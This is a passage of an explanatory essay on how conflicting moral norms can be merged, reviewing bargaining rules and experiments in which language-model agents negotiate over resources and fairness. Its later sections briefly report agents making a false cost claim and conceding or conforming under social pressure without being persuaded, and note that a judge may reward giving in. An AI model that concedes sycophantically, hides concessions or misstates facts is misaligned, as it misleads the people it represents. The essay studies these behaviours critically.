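Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise here. The weighted totals are 6 for calling the police, 8 for telling the parents and 4 for doing nothing. But suppose the privacy-first group thinks that ten times as much is at stake, so that its scores are 0, 80 and 100. The totals become 6, 36.8 and 40, so the homes do nothing, and 40 percent of the town has overruled the rest by caring more or claiming to care more.

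*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this bias towards minorities with strong opinions fanaticism. Like the utilitarian bargaining rule, the method has to compare different groups' scores on a common scale. We could rescale the scores so that each group's best option gets 10 and its worst gets 0, but a group that sincerely believes more is at stake can object that rescaling erases that view.

Bargaining under the Nash rule avoids the comparison because the result doesn't depend on the scale of either group's scores. Suppose the town will use the proportional lottery if the groups don't agree. Telling the parents is the only option of the three that both groups prefer to that lottery, and it remains the best choice if we allow lotteries between the options and weight the groups by size.

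But the result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the homes will otherwise call the police, any alternative leaves the law-first group worse off, so that group has no reason to accept one. Likewise, the privacy-first group has no reason to compromise if the homes will otherwise do nothing. The groups therefore need to agree on a fallback before they can bargain, and each has a strong interest in which one they choose.

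This problem is smaller when the parties can divide what is at stake. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Bargaining also has a natural fallback in this case, which is to spend each theory's share of the budget as that theory recommends. A home's decision about whether to call the police can't be divided like this.

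### Simulated negotiations over fairness

Some researchers have started to compare such procedures in simulations. *Bargaining Over Bias* notes that the designers of AI systems almost always choose fairness settings on their own, and proposes a Fairness Debt Contract that stakeholders would negotiate instead. It has three terms:

- δ, a fairness threshold, which limits the disparity between groups
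- H, the weight given to harm
- α, an accuracy budget

For a system that screens job applicants, for example, δ could limit the difference between men's and women's chances of an interview.

A 2026 study compared four negotiation protocols and a hybrid called Median-then-Nash in simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. The hybrid, which uses medians to narrow the range of possible terms before the stakeholders bargain, reached agreement in every round, while a protocol that required unanimity never did. The stakeholders' total satisfaction was 4.06 with the hybrid, about 60% higher than the 2.54 with Nash bargaining alone.

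A median is a good starting point because exaggeration has little effect on it and an outsider can easily check it. If three stakeholders propose thresholds of 2%, 3% and 10%, the median is 3%, and it stays at 3% if the third stakeholder asks for 50% instead.

The comparison with Nash bargaining is less convincing. The researchers measured success by adding up the stakeholders' satisfaction, so a supporter of the Nash rule could object that this standard is utilitarian. The totals also don't show how satisfaction was distributed, or whether the contracts would be good for the people the system affects.

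Taking the median of each term separately can also produce a package that nobody wants. Suppose each of three stakeholders insists on a different safeguard and doesn't mind losing the other two. For each safeguard, two of the three propose leaving it out, so the median contract contains none. This resembles the diesel debate, where different majorities on separate points led to a decision that most of the panel opposed. Bargaining after taking the medians could correct this, but only if the narrowed range still includes a better package.

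### Who chooses the merging rule?

Any party that loses under one merging rule can ask why the group didn't use another. Expert 2 could demand a vote on the ban itself, and the smart home's family could reject the democratic principle for comparing values. These are also disagreements about norms. Bargaining doesn't avoid the problem, because the parties can disagree about the bargaining rule too.

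Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, make a similar criticism of three ways to give AI systems values: crowdsourcing moral judgments, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and training them to follow a written set of principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives strong enough evidence that the system's answer is right or makes it politically legitimate. Someone who disagrees therefore has little reason to accept the answer.

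One response is to choose the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. The philosopher John Rawls proposed imagining that we choose principles for society without knowing our own place in it, from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes how Frohlich and Oppenheimer based an experiment on this idea, in which people considered four principles of fairness behind such a veil. A veil should reduce self-serving bias, but it can't remove sincere disagreement. Hiding which town each council represented would not have helped when each council held the principle that favoured the other town.

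Another response is to look for a fair process instead of the correct principles. *A Matter of Principle?* argues that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes, because the way these systems operate needs to be justified to the people they affect. People often obey laws they voted against. They may also find it easier to agree on a process than on a single decision, because the process will cover many future decisions and nobody knows which ones they will lose. However, a group that expects to be in the minority every time has much less reason to accept majority voting.

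Sometimes the parties don't need to agree on a rule, because several rules lead to the same decision. In the town's smart-home dispute, adding the original scores and bargaining from the lottery both lead to telling the parents, so supporters of either method can accept that decision. It is therefore worth trying several plausible rules before arguing about which is right. This won't always help. In the diesel debate, merging the rankings and merging the graphs both lead to rejecting the ban, but a direct vote would approve the ban.

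The parties may also decide not to merge their norms. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* rejects the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they talked long enough. It treats lasting disagreement as normal and recommends adapting AI systems to their context and community, with several centres of authority instead of one. This could work well for smart homes, since one household's rules needn't apply next door. It is much less useful to the two councils, which get a well only if both apply for the same site.

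## Do language-model agents with different norms reach agreement?

A program that merges norms needs someone to choose the merging rule. Agents built on language models can instead talk to each other or guess what the others will do. To judge how much different norms hurt their coordination, we first need to know how well they coordinate when their norms are the same.

### Robots with one goal

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different target, and the team's time was the number of steps until the last robot arrived. Every robot had its own copy of the same model. The robots ranked the targets and exchanged their rankings once. If two wanted the same target, each separately named the robot that should have it. If they named different robots, they waited a step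 and tried once more. If they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from target G and 5 from target H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Under a fixed rule that favours the lower-numbered robot, robot 1 goes to G and robot 2 to H, so the team needs 8 steps. If both robots choose robot 2 for G instead, robot 1 goes to H and the team needs only 5 steps.

Over 3,500 trials the robots had 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots.

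| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, robots decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
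| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The Gemma teams came close to the best possible assignment, which would have taken 13.17 steps on average. Every model also beat the fixed rule on average, and the number of trials that ran out of time fell from 37 to 9. However, robots can agree easily and still plan poorly. The Qwen robots agreed on nearly all their conflicts but had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma robots, because they more often chose the same targets.

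Coordination should have been very easy here, because the robots had identical payoffs and information, and each knew that the others were copies of itself. Copies of a model also tend to give the same answer to almost identical prompts, whatever the reason for that answer. Even so, the Llama 3.1 robots disagreed at the first attempt in 39% of conflicts. So when small models fail to agree in other experiments, the cause may be a lack of skill rather than a difference in norms.

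### Eight patients and two ethical standards

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave two agents different standards and had them divide a hospital's resources among eight patients who differed in age, sex, race, wealth, condition and chance of survival. One group included a 78-year-old with cancer, a six-year-old refugee who needed surgery and a 41-year-old with respiratory failure. The hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited amounts of two medicines.

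Agent A followed one of six ethical frameworks. Its partner was either agent B, which had no framework, or agent C, which was instructed to favour some patients over others out of prejudice. The agents debated for three rounds, each proposing a full allocation with reasons and responding to the other's, and each then submitted a final allocation. In each round, a program searched a philosophical text, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and added relevant passages to A's prompt. There were 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of partner.

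Most of the scores start from the share of a patient's needs that an allocation meets. The utilitarian score multiplies each patient's share by their chance of survival and adds up the results. The Rawlsian score is the share of the worst-off patient. The table gives the scores for both agents' final allocations, with A's first. (A prioritarian gives extra weight to helping people who are worse off, and care ethics gives extra weight to people who are vulnerable or depend on others.)

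| A's framework | Utilitarian score (A, B) | Worst-off patient (A, B) | Worst-off patient (A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17, 5.05 | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.23 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11, 4.95 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.28 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94, 4.69 | 0.67, 0.37 | 0.59, 0.06 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54, 5.45 | 0.74, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| Care ethics | 5.40, 5.19 | 0.70, 0.53 | 0.62, 0.19 |

The agents usually had not reached agreement by the end. When agent A was Rawlsian, its final allocation met 67% of the worst-off patient's needs, while agent B's met 37%. When A faced the prejudiced agent C instead, A's allocation met 59% of those needs and C's met 6%.

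Chaki and colleagues write that the debates led to a joint allocation fairer than either agent would have reached alone. They don't establish this, because they score each agent's final allocation separately and don't give average scores for the first round. The agents do seem to have influenced each other, though. C had the same instructions throughout, but its score for the worst-off patient ranged from 0.06 to 0.50 depending on its partner's framework. C also seems to have influenced A, since under every framework A treated the worst-off patient less well when paired with C than with B.

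One debate that Chaki and colleagues print in full, between a utilitarian agent A and another agent B, suggests that apparent agreement may be only partly due to persuasion. A first gave an intensive-care bed to a nine-year-old with organ failure and a ventilator to a 22-year-old with a brain injury. B swapped the two allocations, arguing that the 22-year-old had the better chance of survival (84% against 51%), and A accepted. That looks like persuasion, since a utilitarian should care about B's reason. But A also accepted moving a surgical slot from a patient with an 89% chance of survival to one with a 13% chance, which is hard to defend on utilitarian grounds.

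By the end of this debate, the two allocations differed in only 5 of their 48 entries. Neither was usable, because the hospital had 45 units of one medicine and the agents had handed out 50 and 53. In A's allocation, the share of the worst-off patient's needs that were met had also fallen from a half to a quarter since the first round.

### Why didn't the utilitarian agent score best on the utilitarian measure?

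The utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, lower than the prioritarian agent (5.54) and the care-ethics agent (5.40). The Rawlsian agent came fourth of five on the Rawlsian measure. Chaki and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in leaning towards helping the disadvantaged, which instructions don't fully override. They connect this with earlier findings that language models lean left politically.

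A simpler explanation may be the scoring, which counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twenty. This rewards agents for spreading supplies thinly, which an agent worried about disadvantaged patients may do anyway. A utilitarian agent that concentrates medicine on the patients who would benefit most loses points for it. Chaki and colleagues' significance tests don't settle the matter, because they compare A with its partner and not one framework with another. Instructing an agent to be utilitarian doesn't guarantee the highest utilitarian score, but we can't tell whether the model or the scoring is responsible.

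The appeal to Arrow's theorem is less convincing. Chaki and colleagues treat the agents' failure to converge as a consequence of Arrow's proof that no rule for merging rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. But the theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Two parties can still agree in a particular case, and a rule that breaks one of the conditions can still produce a decision every time. The theorem also can't explain prejudice that came from a prompt, or a plan that uses more medicine than the hospital has.

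The experiment used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with the medicine. It is less clear whether they would agree more often, because better arithmetic doesn't help an agent choose between Rawls's and Mill's principles.

### Two readings of "fair"

Agents can also disagree about fairness when they have the same instructions. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had one agent bargain for self-driving cars and another for human drivers over how to divide the width of a road. In each round, both agents publicly claimed a share, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than the whole road. They had five rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a share by 10%. If they never agreed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic, worth 34% less than the same share in the first round. Both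 would have done better by agreeing to that division at once, so every failure to agree was an impasse.

The instructions told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to find a division fair to both sides. Each pairing had 135 trials.

| Agent for self-driving cars | Agent for human drivers | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 32% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 55% |
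| Fair | Aggressive | 84% |
| Fair | Fair | 99% |

An aggressive agent is selfish, so most of this table reflects a conflict of interest. A fair agent did much less to bring about agreement when it represented human drivers (55%) than when it represented self-driving cars (84%). All the agents had read traffic-safety notes explaining that self-driving cars and human drivers need different amounts of space. The fair agent for human drivers used slow reaction times and safety gaps to justify larger claims. When the experimenters removed the notes, agreement in this pairing rose from 55% to 70%.

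This resembles the self-serving bias of the unions and school boards that chose convenient districts for comparison. The agent had a role and some facts that suited that role, but it was not told to interpret fairness in its own side's favour. More information made agreement less likely, as it did for some human negotiators. This interpretation is based on reading the agents' messages, and all the agents used one small model, Gemma 3 12B.

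*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a companion paper, looks at how the talks broke down. Of all 1,080 trials, with and without the safety notes, 69.4% ended in agreement. It reports that conflict escalated in every breakdown but in only 2.7% of agreements. Escalation may cause breakdown, or it may just be what a breakdown looks like.

When both agents were fair, they almost always agreed, but in about a quarter of trials each gave up space that the other didn't take, which left enough of the road unclaimed to fail the experimenters' test of efficiency.

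### Agreements that leave both sides worse off

Agents that share ideas of fairness can waste value even when none of them makes an aggressive claim. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) asked pairs of agents to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent a value of 150, but each would get 200 by taking all of the good it prefers. The equal split is therefore not optimal under any welfare function that satisfies Pareto-optimality.

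Two Llama models reached a deal in 90% and 93% of trials when talking freely. On average, the deals captured about 75% of the available value, the same as equal splits would have. A fixed format for offers raised agreement to 100% and value to 76–84%. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations their software had recorded as failures for the smaller model and found that two were agreements. In a separate task, three agents had to divide five jobs and succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. We can conclude little from that result, because the prompts were not set up as planned and the task may have been too hard for the same small model.

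People's norms of fair exchange can also hinder agreement. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but every other colour had a different private value for each player. Groups of language models then played the same games, as did groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept or refuse.

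The three kinds of player traded differently:

- People tended to offer about one chip for one chip.
- The language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and their partners usually accepted.
- The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused, but these agents still gained the most overall.

One-for-one trading ignores what the chips are worth, even though it looks fair. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.20 to the seller and $0.40 to the buyer, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Trading five red chips for three green ones would leave each side $0.50 better off, but in a one-for-one trade the buyer would lose $0.10 per chip. A seller who insists on equal numbers would therefore lose the deal.

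GPT-4o's groups gained about as much in total as the human groups did, but the people traded evenly while GPT-4o gave chips away. In the version published in March 2026, which covers several frontier models, Qian and colleagues again found that language models made conciliatory offers and that other language models usually accepted them. The experiment identifies a norm that people, but not models, seem to bring to trading. It doesn't show what happens when the two trade with each other, because no group included both.

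More recent models still leave value unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and found that they reached agreement easily. Claude's deals came close to the largest possible total in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. Only 8.5% and 8.1%, respectively, were also fair. The fairness test multiplied the two sides' gains, as the Nash rule does, and was lenient enough to pass a deal on the frontier that gave one side 72% of the value.

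Some failures to agree have causes other than fairness. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that involved a false claim about costs. The seller recorded in its notes that one price would give it a profit of 2.6, but concluded that it should push higher because the buyer had already moved up. The two ended without a deal. This was ordinary hard bargaining, and better information about costs could have prevented the failure. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models from several providers bargained over supply contracts and reached efficient agreements, but late. Stronger models behaved irrationally less often.

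### Agreeing without talking

When agents can't communicate, they need some option that stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at different places around a board with valuable disks on it. Each player separately assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and otherwise both lose 20% of its value.

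Each player wants more disks, but any division is an equilibrium as long as the players choose the same one. An obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearest player. Aharon and colleagues paired the choices of the model GPT-oss-120B with choices that university students had made in an earlier study. The model played much like a program that follows the nearest-player rule, and few disks were contested. The students averaged 32.0 points and the model 28.5. When the smaller GPT-oss-20B replaced it, the smaller model averaged about the same, but the students' average fell to 18.8.

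Telling the larger model to be greedy slightly reduced its own average, to 27.3. Longer reasoning didn't help either model. In Aharon and colleagues' other coordination games, long chains of reasoning often ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option on the list.

Agreement is easier on the board than in most normative disagreements because distance gives both players the same rule. Aharon and colleagues show that when different options stand out to the two players, they are not guaranteed to find a common focal point. The model and the students happened to notice the same thing. On questions that relied on local culture, people in Nottingham coordinated much better than the models until the experimenters told the models to pick the answer most culturally relevant to humans. Two agents could therefore each coordinate well with their own kind but fail with each other, as the US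 and Indian driving models did.

### Norms that a group makes for itself

The agents in these experiments had to work with the norms they brought. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented in 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let groups of agents write their own norms. The agents fished from a shared lake where the fish could run out. In each round they chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish someone, saw how well others were doing, and then proposed and voted on a norm for the group. Nobody told them how their actions would affect the stock of fish.

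Each agent began with a short statement of its values. An altruistic agent might have "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in a lake where fish multiplied slowly and in one where they multiplied fast, and measured how many rounds passed before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

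Differences in starting norms did little to reduce survival. In the lake with fast-growing fish, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while the mix of starting norms explained only 2%. In the other lake, the mix had no significant effect on its own, though its effect varied by model. Altruism wasn't always an advantage, because some altruistic groups caught too little and starved.

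Voting made more difference than copying successful agents when Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the models and removed one or both features.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor copy | 16.2 |
| Copy only | 17.6 |
| Vote and copy | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

The figure of 23 is an estimate. It assumes that Gupta and colleagues' overall average of 21.0 rounds covers all four versions. Selfish groups that could only vote survived for 38.2 rounds on average, perhaps because nobody could copy a neighbour who was doing well by overfishing.

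A vote gives the group one norm to follow, but it doesn't show that the losers accept it. Survival is also an indirect measure of agreement, since a group could last a long time under a norm that half its members think is unfair. The altruistic and selfish agents had different instructions, but every agent in a group ran on the same model.

### Agents from different developers

The norms of agents in the lake tended to cluster by developer. OpenAI's two models produced similar norms, as did the Llama models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each company's training methods affect its models' norms in a consistent way. If so, agents from two companies could start with different norms even if their users give them the same instructions.

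Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, and models could disagree if their specifications treat fairness differently. Comparing the companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of the specifications, because the models also differ in training data and general ability. A cleaner experiment would give copies of a single model different companies' specifications and have them bargain. Comparing the results with those from the companies' own models on the same tasks would then show how much of the disagreement the specifications explain. None of the experiments described here does this.

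The closest study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did not give its agents rival norms. It tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in every possible pairing, using the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points. When the agents played once, all the recent models almost always cheated.

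Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. In the table, 0 is what the agents would get if everyone cheated, and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that score well become more common.

| Change to the game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with long histories | 0.23 | not tested |
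| New partners each round, with short histories | 0.32 | not tested |
| The same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract changes the payoffs by requiring one player to give points to another. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose they sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

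A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to. It might announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. Delegating is then no riskier than defecting, because the mediator defects on a player's behalf unless the other player has delegated too.

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves. They voted by approving any proposals they liked, and a random draw settled ties. In the well dispute, if each council proposed a contract for its preferred site and approved only that one, the vote would tie and the draw would give each site an equal chance. The councils would still disagree about what is fair, but they would have a way to choose a site, as long as both signed the winning contract. A council that objected to choosing at random could still refuse to sign.

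CoopEval doesn't test whether agents with different norms can reach agreement. In most of its games, everyone can see what cooperation would look like, and the mechanisms remove the temptation to cheat. The agents almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow social norms in their explanations. Contracts also didn't always solve coordination problems. They failed for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in a game where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together.

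### Who supplied the norms?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the agents what to care about and then measured how the agents pursued it. Anagnou and Salge object that such results follow largely from the payoffs and goals in the prompt. An agent's *stake*, in their terms, is whatever it acts as if it cares about. In one game, two agents gain 100 points if they choose the same name for an object and lose 50 if they don't. Groups of agents settle on a shared name, but the points reward them for doing so. The experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention, but it doesn't show which conventions they would form without the points.

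The objection is stronger against some studies than others. Chaki and colleagues wrote the prejudice into agent C's prompt, so C's prejudice is not a finding. CoopEval instructed its agents to be selfish, so its results are little evidence of how they would treat a supplier or a colleague. The objection applies only partly to the two traffic agents. The experimenters supplied the word "fair" and the safety notes, but the agent for human drivers combined them in its own favour.

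Deployed agents often have vague goals. In one of Anagnou and Salge's examples, a purchasing agent is told to get a good deal, but its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim comes with a score, so we can't use payoffs to predict which one the agent will favor. To find out which tendencies are already present, Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing how models behave with and without explicit payoffs, and before and after the final stages of training.

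Experiments with assigned norms are still useful despite that objection. Someone who wants to know whether a Rawlsian agent and a utilitarian one can agree has to assign those norms. But the results are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use will disagree in this way.

### Agreement or giving in?

A high rate of agreement can mean that agents found a deal both could accept, or that one of them gave way. Language models have a known tendency to give way. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models read several other participants' wrong answers before answering questions they had already answered correctly on their own. Many switched to the group's answer, especially when the group was large or the model was unsure.

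Some of this conformity may be sensible, since a group's unanimity is usually some evidence for its view. An experiment by Bito and colleagues, also described by Anagnou and Salge, separates learning from social pressure. Models heard others argue for the opposite option, then voted on questions that had no correct answer. They went along with the group more often when it supposedly had extra information. Five of the six models also did so more often under social pressures that gave them no better reason to change their view, such as a named vote, a performance review or the prospect of working with the same colleagues again.

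Contracts can also hide concessions. In CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under contracts, while the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning first averaged 1.14. A score above 1 means an agent earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, at someone else's expense. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice", though its scores varied a lot between games. The problem mostly disappeared after selection made the occasional cheats less common.

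Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that training is partly responsible for early concessions. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model that has learned to agree may accept a bad deal in a negotiation without having been persuaded.

Experimenters can check for this in several ways. Zhou and colleagues asked each agent for a private target as well as a public claim in every round. If an agent's public claim falls while its private target stays the same, it has conceded without changing its mind. A secret vote after the talks would work similarly. Experimenters can also score the outcome by each agent's own standard, which shows that the utilitarian hospital agent gave up a surgical slot it should have defended. They also need to look at what agents do afterwards because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, an agent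 may apologise and promise to change without doing so.

An agent can reasonably concede when the alternative is an impasse, but the person it represents may not know how much it has conceded.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes a method for training language models to negotiate conflicts of values, in which another language model judges whether they have agreed. The researchers used different judges for training and testing because a judge may be biased. A judge that checks only for agreement could still reward the agent that gives in fastest.
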